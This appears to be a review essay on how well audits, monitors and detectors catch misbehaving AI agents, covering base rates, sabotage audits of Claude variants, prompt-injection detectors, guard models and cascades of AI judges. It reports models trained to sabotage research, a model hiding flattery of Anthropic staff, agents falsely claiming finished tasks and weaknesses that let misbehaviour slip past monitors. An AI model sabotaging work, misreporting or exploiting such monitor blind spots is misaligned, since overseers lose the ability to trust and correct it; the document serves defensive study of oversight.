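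The second agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This experiment did include innocent models, but the agent was told what to look for. The third agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours without such a description. However, it produced many possibly concerning transcripts, and a person then had to review them and do much of the work of rejecting false alarms.

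### An audit of deliberately sabotaging models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audits. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it, and used two benign versions as controls. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results.

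Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. On its own, the automated auditor found only one of the three.

For the other two models, scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left it out, and the models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. Averaging hides rare events. Suppose a model commits sabotage in 20 of 2,000 transcripts, and those score 9 out of 10 while the rest score 3. The average rises only from 3.00 to 3.06, but someone who reads the 50 highest-scoring transcripts will see all 20. Bowman found most of his evidence this way.

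The automated auditor's apparent performance depended on the choice of benign models. All five models, three saboteurs and two benign, misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. Treutlein and colleagues note that scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with that version. But the same comparison would probably have flagged the two benign models as well.

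Five models are too few to give reliable error rates. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. Neither of the two benign models was flagged, but with so few, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is still 78%. The saboteurs were also relatively easy to catch because they sometimes sabotaged openly, for example by destroying files. Treutlein and colleagues expect models whose sabotage always looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. Catching them might require measuring average performance over many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their automated auditors do effectively.

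### How repeated tests change the base-rate problem

An audit of a whole model combines evidence from many transcripts, so signals that would be weak evidence to a detector reading one transcript can add up to strong evidence about the model.

Suppose a bad model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and a monitor catches 90% of that misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts. The monitor will flag 1% of an innocent model's transcripts and about 1.9% of the bad model's. Slightly more than half of the flags on the bad model are false, but a long enough test can still distinguish the two models by their overall flag rates.

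| Number of transcripts | Expected flags, innocent model | Expected flags, bad model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 189 |

The two models are almost impossible to tell apart with 100 transcripts, but with 10,000 independent transcripts, a threshold of about 138 flags would misclassify either model less than once in 10,000 audits.

This calculation assumes that the auditor knows how often the monitor flags an innocent model. If some innocent models are more erratic than others and trigger flags on 1.9% of their transcripts, counting flags will not distinguish them from the bad model, however many tests the auditor runs. The innocent models in Anthropic's experiment had this problem. The auditor needs to either compare several innocent models or read the flagged transcripts for acts that an innocent model would almost never commit. In separate tests,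 Treutlein and colleagues found that the innocent models never committed blatant sabotage, so even one confirmed case would have been strong evidence that a model was bad.

The tests also have to include situations in which the model would misbehave. In one *AuditBench* example, the model has a hidden tendency to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. A tool that made the model generate likely user messages produced some in which users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Conversations with users who never mention Anthropic would not have revealed the behaviour, however many were run. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it creates the same problem.

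The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller audit, in which an automated auditor tested each model twenty times for each of four behaviours that would weaken human control over it. If a model never misbehaves in twenty independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios could be as high as 14%. A clean result may also mean that the model did not notice an opportunity to misbehave. In one scenario, several models did nothing wrong only because they had not noticed that a planned shutdown would interrupt their work. The report cautions that the results do not establish what a model would do in deployment.

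### How likely was the model to be bad in the first place?

Bayes' rule still applies to whole models, but the prior probability is much harder to estimate. A company can have millions of transcripts and, at least in principle, measure how often they contain misbehaviour, but it may have only ten models. If perfect audits found no bad models among the ten, the share of bad models among similar ones could still be as high as 26%. Future models may also differ from past ones in ways that make the past share irrelevant.

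The table shows how much the prior matters for a hypothetical audit that flags 90% of bad models and 5% of innocent ones.

| Probability that the model is bad before the audit | After a flag | After no flag |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

False alarms are much easier to handle when there are few models to audit. A company that audits ten models a year with a 5% false-positive rate would have about one false alarm every two years, and could investigate each one for weeks. At the same rate, auditing a million transcripts would produce 50,000 false alarms. For whole models, missed misbehaviour is therefore a more serious problem than false alarms, because a single bad model may do thousands of research tasks after it passes an audit.

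An auditor can also combine audits of separate projects to judge the model that did them. If a model sabotaged every project, an auditor with Astra's AUROC of 0.74 would need about 15 independent projects to catch it 90% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. If it sabotaged one project in ten, the auditor would need roughly 1,500. Both figures come from the normal-distribution model and assume that the auditor knows how suspicious an honest model's projects usually look. The combined result could show that the model sabotages research, but someone would still have to identify the affected projects.

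## Do detectors work on tasks and kinds of misbehaviour they were not built for?

Detectors trained on one collection of cases often fail on another, even if they were almost perfect on the first. Language models that follow written instructions, without special training for the task, transfer much better, but they can still raise many false alarms. When researchers tried one such monitor on two collections of AI agents' work, most of its flags would have been false if 2% of the cases had involved misbehaviour.

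### The closed-world assumption

Most machine learning assumes that the cases a system handles in use will resemble its training data. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that this closed-world assumption fails in network security. Researchers had built many detectors that learned what normal traffic looked like and flagged departures from it, yet few operators used them. A spam filter works because new spam closely resembles earlier spam. But an intrusion detector has to find kinds of attack that were not in its training data, and ordinary traffic varies so much that most unusual activity is harmless.

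An AI agent may misbehave in a way its developer did not foresee, which lowers the monitor's recall. Honest agents also keep getting new tools, customers and tasks, and if the monitor flags this unfamiliar work, its false-positive rate rises.

### Hijacked agents at a realistic prevalence

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions planted there by an attacker and follow them instead of the user's request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of this in the record of an agent's tool calls.

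In a review of eleven published evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases in the test sets that mixed good and bad cases. None of the eleven varied that share to test what would happen if attacks were rarer, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed some evaluations.

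Their own tests began with AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic transcripts covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. One detector combined ten simple features, such as the number of steps, with how often the agent used each tool. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold chosen on the training data to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77% of those in the test set and flagged 19% of innocent transcripts. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack caught.

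The reported precision of 7.6% at 2% prevalence depends heavily on which innocent cases are in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent transcripts but 38.7% of the hard negatives, which made up 27% of the innocent cases. Precision would be 11.7% if all the innocent cases were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The benchmark's designers chose the 27% share, and operators should not expect to find the same share in their own traffic.

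### Good scores for the wrong reason

Abbasi and colleagues then took detectors trained on AgentDrift and ran them on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by five commercial models. They also trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo itself, to check whether the task could be learned.

| What the detector reads | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained there |
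|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten simple features | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Simple features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Simple features and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Words in the transcript | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector fell to about chance on a benchmark it was not trained on. The drop was most striking for the word-based detector, which was nearly perfect on either benchmark when trained on that benchmark. It had learned patterns that came from how the researchers made the data. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary innocent training transcripts but in only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no innocent run.

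The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful attack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure. It does show that an AUROC of 0.999 on one benchmark may not predict performance on another.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a smaller drop in detectors of malicious prompts. He used 18 datasets to compare ordinary cross-validation, which tests probes on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, with a stricter test on a dataset left out of training. For a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in the stricter test. Under the normal model used earlier, this would cut recall at 1% false positives from about 92% to 34%.

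Part of the reason is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only innocent ones, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and several standard remedies did not remove it.

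### New tools and longer inputs

A detector can also fail on a familiar benchmark if the agent uses unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from the detectors at test time. When they hid every name, the AUROC of the detector that uses the order of tool calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The simplest detector, which does not use tool names, stayed at 0.830. The order-based detector lost its advantage over the simplest one when roughly half the tool calls used unknown tools.

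The detector represented every unknown tool with the same set of numbers. Its training data contained no unknown tools, so those numbers were close to arbitrary, and they happened to push scores towards "attack". Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed the resulting false alarms. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names were missing at test time.

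Thresholds also failed for other reasons. Another detector converted each step into a numerical summary of its meaning, so it could get some information from a tool name it had not seen before. On familiar kinds of task, it flagged only 0.1% of innocent transcripts. When the researchers left one kind of task out of training and tested the detector on it, that rate rose to about 5% for medical and coding tasks and 11% for web tasks. Recall fell to 35% for banking tasks.

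Long inputs also cause problems. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts to spot requests for help with cyber-attacks did badly on long ones. One common design raised too many false alarms on long prompts, and a redesigned probe did better. Averages can hide such failures. In *The Oversight Gap*, the mean score of the seven monitors declined smoothly as transcripts grew longer, even though the scores of two of them collapsed.

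### Does a general-purpose model transfer better?

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that was not trained on either benchmark. At each step, it gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the new step serves an aim other than the user's. The model sees the tool names and the details of each call, but not what the tools returned, so it never reads the attacker's text. The monitor flags the whole transcript if it flags any step.

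On AgentDojo, where the trained detectors had fallen to chance, AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and 0.934 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. It may have carried over because its prompt focuses on what makes an agent hijacked rather than on the wording or length of a transcript. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may somewhat overstate how well it works on new tasks.

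Running the same prompt on two models gives direct evidence of what a more capable model adds. The table uses the monitor's own yes-or-no verdicts.

| Benchmark and model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift, Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
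| AgentDrift, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, Claude caught almost as many attacks as Llama with less than a quarter of the false alarms. Llama could get some of that gain from a stricter threshold. Under the normal model, Llama would catch roughly two-thirds of attacks at Claude's false-positive rate, with a precision of about 26%. Claude therefore seems to distinguish attacks from harmless cases better, but its advantage is mainly that it catches attacks a stricter Llama monitor would miss.

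Claude's false-positive rate is based on only 392 innocent runs, of which it flagged about 15, and the 95% interval for its precision is 20% to 59%. A few of those flags resulted from refusals. The monitor queries the model once per step and flags any step for which it gets no usable answer, and Claude refused 174 of these queries on AgentDojo. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8% and, if recall stayed the same, precision would be about 39%.

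On AgentDrift, the order reversed, and Claude flagged 31.3% of the innocent transcripts. A Llama 3.3 70B model had generated that benchmark, which may have given the Llama monitor an advantage, and Claude ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Even if these factors explain the result, the false-positive rate still matters to someone deciding whether to use the monitor. With the same prompt, Claude's rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift as on the other benchmark, a larger difference than the one between the two models on either benchmark.

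General capability can let a detector recognise misbehaviour in a setting it has never seen, but the detector may still flag far too much innocent work there. At 0.1% prevalence, Claude's precision on AgentDojo would be about 2%, and Llama's 0.5%.

A general-purpose model does not always beat a simple detector on tasks similar to the detector's training data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. Classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human review. They reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on new tasks, but those tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training data. The word-based detector's performance collapsed on AgentDojo, so it would be rash to assume that these classifiers would work on other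 benchmarks.

### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

Another approach is to flag cases because they are unusual, whether or not they look harmful. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this approach. Existing safety classifiers were trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find one that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own classifiers, which they call guard models, on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and lying about the use of software tools.

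At a 1% false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of familiar harmful conversations but an average of only 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar failures. Detection rates for those seven ranged from 83% for replies that try to control the user to zero for insecure code.

Larger models did better on average. Recall on unfamiliar failures rose from 21.5% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 28.5% with the 32-billion-parameter one, and from 21.4% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 32.9% with the 27-billion-parameter one. Size helped with failures that resembled the training data, but no guard model of any size caught any of the insecure code, which did not resemble that data.

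Feng and colleagues then added two measures of unfamiliarity to the guard model's score. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a language model trained on safe conversations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's internal activations are from those that safe conversations usually produce. Together they raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average recall on the unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 39.2%. They also brought the smallest Qwen model's recall to 29.9%, slightly above that of the guard model twenty times its size.

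The two measures caused false positives on safe conversations translated into Swahili, a language missing from the guard model's safety training. The guard model alone flagged none of these conversations. With both measures added, it flagged 97.8% of them, even though the threshold still allowed only 1% false positives on familiar conversations.

A small share of unfamiliar conversations is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain one of the new failures, and 1% of the harmless ones are as unfamiliar as the Swahili set. The guard model alone would have a precision of 3.1%. Adding the two measures would find more of the failures but roughly double the false alarms, lowering precision to 2.0%.

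Developers can reduce false positives on a particular kind of harmless novelty by adding examples of it to the detector's reference data. With Mahalanobis distance alone, adding only 20 Swahili conversations cut the Swahili false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing recall. But someone has to notice each kind of harmless novelty first, and real traffic will keep producing others.

The benefit also shrank at a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% on familiar conversations, the two measures raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. That average also includes the familiar harmful conversations. The researchers did not test any false-positive rate close to the 0.03% that rarer misbehaviour would require.

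Asking a model to rate conversations did not fix low recall in MOOD, unlike in AgentDojo. Feng and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, without safety examples, and had them rate each conversation from 0 to 100 against written principles. At 1% false positives, five of the six models caught no unfamiliar failures, and the sixth caught 13.6%. The models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false positives at 1%. These were fairly small models from 2024. A current frontier model might do much better, but MOOD did not include one.

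### What is a false-positive rate on clean cases worth?

Researchers often measure false alarms on tidy examples. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.04% for a monitor of reasoning errors, which is two false flags among 193 solutions chosen because they contained no errors. With so few solutions, the true rate on similar ones could be as high as 3.7%. An agent's honest work also contains abandoned attempts and mistakes the agent later corrects, and the test does not show how many of these the monitor would flag.

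A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the kind of harmless prompts it is tested on. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector of harmful prompts on seven collections of harmless ones. The detector flagged no school mathematics problems or coding prompts, but it flagged between 3% and 6% of a collection of everyday instructions, depending on the underlying model. The average across all seven collections was below 1.5%, which would be a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate for a general chatbot.

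The overall rate is a weighted average. If a share h of innocent cases are hard negatives, and the detector flags a share f₁ of ordinary innocent cases and f₂ of hard negatives, then

f = (1 − h)f₁ + hf₂

When a detector's false-positive rate is very low, most of its false positives come from hard negatives. Suppose a detector never flags ordinary work but flags 38.7% of hard negatives, as the first AgentDrift detector did. If one in every 1,000 innocent cases were a hard negative, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.039%. At 0.035% prevalence, the rate can be no higher than about 0.03% if half the flags are to be correct. The same detector would have a false-positive rate of zero on a test set that contained only ordinary work.

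A test can also overstate the false-positive rate if it contains more hard negatives than real traffic does. If only 1% of an operator's innocent transcripts were hard negatives, instead of AgentDrift's 27%, that detector's false-positive rate would be about 12% rather than 19%. Synthetic transcripts may also contain oddities that real agents rarely produce. And some false alarms in a test are cases that an operator would want to see, such as an agent that started to obey an attacker and then failed. AgentDojo's labels count a flag on such an agent as a false positive. Its records include 4,987 attacks that did not achieve their goal, of which AlignmentCheck flagged 21% with Llama and 6% with Claude.

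Separate false-positive rates for different kinds of innocent case are therefore more useful than a single average. Kramár and colleagues tracked false positives separately for ordinary unrelated requests, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and long samples of random traffic. An operator can weight rates like these by the mix of cases in its own traffic, but it first has to find out what that mix is.

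## Can several checks in sequence remove most false alarms?

Several checks in sequence can remove most false alarms if they make different mistakes, but AI models that read the same text often make the same ones. In the usual arrangement, called a cascade, a detector that needs little compute (the screener) reads everything, a stronger model (the judge) reads only what the screener flags, and people check what both flag. Running the judge only on flagged text saves a lot of compute, but the cascade improves precision only to the extent that the judge can recognise the screener's false alarms.

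### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 cases are misbehaviour, a prevalence of 0.1%. The screener has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| | Misbehaviour | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cases | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screener | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 855 | 999 | 46% |
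| Flagged by both, shared errors | 855 | 17,483 | 5% |

If the judge passes 35% of the screener's false alarms instead of 2%, as in the last row, that change alone lowers precision from almost half to about one in twenty.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer defences, gives the general rule that the likelihood ratios of successive checks multiply if their errors are independent. The screener's ratio of 19 and the judge's of 45 would then combine to 855, which very few single detectors could match. The review also describes a judge that repeats the screener's verdict on some of its mistakes and decides the rest independently. If such a judge repeated a third of the screener's false alarms, it would still flag about 35% of them, and if it repeated them all, it would remove none.

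When the checks share errors, the cascade is hardly more precise than the judge alone. A judge that read all 1,000,000 cases would catch 900 bad ones and raise 19,980 false alarms, a precision of 4.3%. The cascade's main advantage in that situation is that the judge reads only about 5% of the cases.

When every stage has to agree, adding stages can only lower recall. The 50 bad cases that the screener misses never reach the judge, and the judge misses some of the others. Before counting human error, the two together catch between 85% and 90% of the misbehaviour, depending on how much their misses overlap. An operator can lower the screener's threshold so that it misses fewer cases, but this sends more cases to the judge.

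*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example of this loss. In its field study, AI agents proposed about 171 possible security flaws in widely used software, and other agents tried to refute them. The refuting agents and later checks rejected about 79%. One candidate that the agents had unanimously rejected was real, and it became a publicly registered vulnerability only because their decision was overridden.

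People at the end of a cascade may not tolerate a precision of 5%. Agarwal notes that the maintainers of curl, a common data-transfer program, closed their scheme for rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Human reviewers can have the same difficulties as the models. If reviewers checked the 18,338 flags in the last row of the table with the same error rates as the human auditors in the research-sabotage study, precision would rise to only about 7%, and the reviewers would discard almost half of the true positives.

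### Do different models make different mistakes?

The best evidence on shared errors comes from panels of AI judges that vote on the same question. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items.

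Kohli measured φ, the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would be worth as much is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For the nine judges, this is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

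Some of those shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But difficulty explained only a small part of the loss, and other studies found similar correlations. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product descriptions for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

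What would such correlations do to the cascade? If the screener and the judge have false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their false alarms have correlation φ, the judge passes this share of the screener's false alarms:

f₂ + φ √[f₂(1 − f₂)(1 − f₁) / f₁]

The table applies this to the same example.

| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms that the judge passes | Flags left for people | Precision |
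|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 1,854 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 4,900 | 17% |
| 0.34 | 23% | 12,200 | 7% |
| 0.53 | 34% | 18,000 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, well below any average these studies report, would cut precision by more than half. Using a judge from another company would help a little, but not nearly enough to bring precision back to 46%. However, the studies measured these correlations on tasks where models often err, and the rare false alarms of a strict monitor may overlap more or less. An operator would have to measure the overlap by counting how many of the screener's known false alarms the judge also flags.

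A screener of a completely different kind can do much better. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied rule-based bug-finding programs at the Chinese company Tencent. The best methods of reviewing the programs' alerts with a language model eliminated 94–98% of the false ones. A rule-based program raises false alarms because it cannot detect, for instance, that a dangerous-looking path through the code can never run, which a language model may easily recognise. The percentage does not show how many real bugs the review also threw out.

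### When the judge can see the earlier verdict

Two checks can also share errors because the result of one influences the other. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this with a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step, such as manufacture or freight, and filed a report in which they could raise an alarm and name the step where the fault began. A separate auditor model read the reports. It was told that there might be no fault and that reporting none was a correct answer.

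The auditor made no allegations in 7,996 fault-free episodes where every agent had stayed silent, but it often endorsed a false alarm when an agent had raised one. It named an innocent party in 34.4% of 2,868 episodes with a false alarm when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and in 62.6% of 281 when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

An ordinary test could easily miss this problem. The Claude agents raised false alarms in only about 1% of their fault-free episodes, so the auditor's false-positive rate across all of those episodes would be about 0.6%. That looks excellent for a detector that reads every episode, but a judge in a cascade reads only the alarms, and this auditor would pass well over half of the false ones. The relevant false-positive rate for a judge is therefore its rate on cases that the screener has wrongly flagged.

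Hiding earlier agents' conclusions from an auditor can help when they are all wrong and hurt when one is right. Arslan deleted only the line in which an agent named the suspected step. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, this raised the auditor's success at finding the right step from 4.1% to 45.2% when no agent had named it, but lowered success from 70.5% to 55.7% when one had. In a smaller test on the same agents' wrong suggestions, deleting the line also helped more capable auditors, raising GPT-5's success from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

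These experiments were exploratory and used synthetic faults. The deletion test measured whether the auditor found the right step, not whether it made fewer false allegations. Still, most cases that reach the judge in a cascade are ones the screener got wrong (98% in the example above), and those are the cases where seeing the screener's verdict does the most harm.

### Two cascades built for deployment

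Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is a cascade.

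The screener is a probe on activations that Claude already produces as it writes, so running it on every exchange adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 sent to the classifier and 500 flagged.

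The comparison with earlier designs shows what the cascade contributed. Compute is relative to the first-generation design, set at 100.

| System | Compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier reading everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

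Moving from one classifier to a cascade hardly changed the share of traffic refused. It mainly saved compute. Compute use fell by a factor of about 40 between the second row and the last, though some of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering. The refusal rates come from different periods, so small differences between them mean little.

A flag rate of 0.05% limits how precise the system can be. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of flags would be correct, even if the system caught every harmful exchange. If one in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% would be correct. The actual precision is unknown because nobody has counted how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

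Cunningham and colleagues give no recall for real traffic either. The nearest evidence is that people trying to defeat the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts, a probe alone missed about 1.4% at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which probably explains why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. But that comparison used attempts to obtain harmful answers, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

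At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues use a cascade to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyber-attacks. The cascade clears a request if a probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash can catch a borderline case that the probe alone would have cleared, so the cascade's recall need not be lower than the probe's. But Flash can't remove the false alarms with the highest probe scores, because the cascade flags those without sending them to Flash.

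On short requests, the probe and Flash each caught 91.4% of the harmful ones. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions, compared with 0.3% and 14.1% for Flash. Because each did better on a different kind of innocent request, they could correct some of each other's mistakes. Sending about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. But the margins of error were wide, and the overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues do not report what share of live traffic the probes flag.

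### Checks that bring new evidence

When two cases have transcripts that look the same, a second reader, however capable, needs information from outside the transcripts to tell them apart. For a program written by a coding agent, a check could run tests that the agent never saw. For a claim to have sent a payment or deleted a file, it could consult the bank's record or the server's log.

The cascade with shared errors left people with 855 real cases and 17,483 false alarms. If the misbehaviour is test cheating, hidden tests could serve as a further check. If 90% of the cheating programs and 1% of the honest ones fail these tests, keeping only the programs that fail would leave about 770 real cases and 175 false alarms, a precision of 81%. The errors shared by the earlier checks do not change these failure rates as long as the hidden test results do not depend on how suspicious the transcript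 looks. Honest programs also contain bugs, so the 1% may be optimistic. A failed hidden test shows only that the program is wrong, so someone still has to establish whether the agent cheated.

Agarwal's most striking failure shows how testing a claim differs from asking for another opinion. Ten AI reviewers, including one from a more capable tier, unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. Another AI instance then compiled the software, ran a test and found that the flaw did not exist.

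The fullest evidence comes from *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks AI-written bug reports by trying to trigger the bugs. One agent checks a report against the code. A second writes a small program or input that should trigger the bug, and runs it. A third runs it again in a fresh environment, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and is told to trust its own results over any earlier claim. Across 12 large software projects, including Firefox and Chromium, the system helped three of the researchers reduce about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs, 108 of which developers had confirmed when the study appeared.

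Zhao and colleagues also compared the system with ordinary coding agents on 96 real bugs and 96 false reports. The table shows how often each claimed to have proved the reported bug was real, whether or not the proof was sound.

| Agent | Claimed proof, real bugs | Claimed proof, false reports | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 94 | 92 | 1.02 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 68 | 14 | 4.9 |
| Codex | 87 | 82 | 1.06 |
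| AnyPoC, same model | 63 | 4 | 16 |

The ordinary agents could also run code, but they claimed success on nearly everything, so their claims were almost worthless as evidence. Many of their proofs only imitated the software or did not work. Running Claude Code twice cost almost as much as *AnyPoC* but still produced only invalid proofs in 132 of the 192 cases.

If 4.5% of reports were real, as in the main search, a ratio of 16 would raise precision to about 43%, while Codex's ratio of 1.06 would leave it below 5%. These figures may overstate *AnyPoC*'s performance, because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected. People had filed the other 48, and *AnyPoC* accepted 8 of them with one model and 1 with the other.

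The checks also lowered recall. *AnyPoC* produced valid proofs for only 62 and 61 of the 96 real bugs, and for about half of those that people had reported. Failing to reproduce a bug does not show that it is absent. In real software, nobody knows how many bugs a system has missed, so *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI research on software vulnerabilities, rates systems by the share of their findings that turn out to be real.

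*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) shows the same trade-off with two checks whose errors do differ. It used a fixed rule and an AI judge to decide whether an agent had triggered a known security bug. The rule ran the agent's input on a repaired version of the software and required it to finish cleanly. In one set of results with 106 real successes, the rule accepted two false successes and the judge accepted three different ones. Requiring both checks to accept a result would have removed all five errors, but it would have kept only 50 of the real successes, compared with 99 for the judge alone.

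### Misbehaviour that no outside fact can settle

Independent evidence is easiest to get when misbehaviour changes something a machine can check. Even then, the check may be impractical. *Antiproof* (2026), another system that confirms vulnerabilities by running them, can give wrong answers when it can't accurately simulate special hardware or another company's login system. Checking may also be impractical when an agent's action depended on a web page or a customer's database that has since changed.

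Sabotaged research is harder to check. Rerunning an experiment exposes invented results, but it will reproduce the wrong answer if the fault is a biased choice of data or an unsuitable comparison. The human auditors in the sabotage study could rerun experiments and still did little better than chance. A new team could design its own experiment, but that might take as much work as the original project. Pooling audits of the same model's projects would not show which results are wrong.

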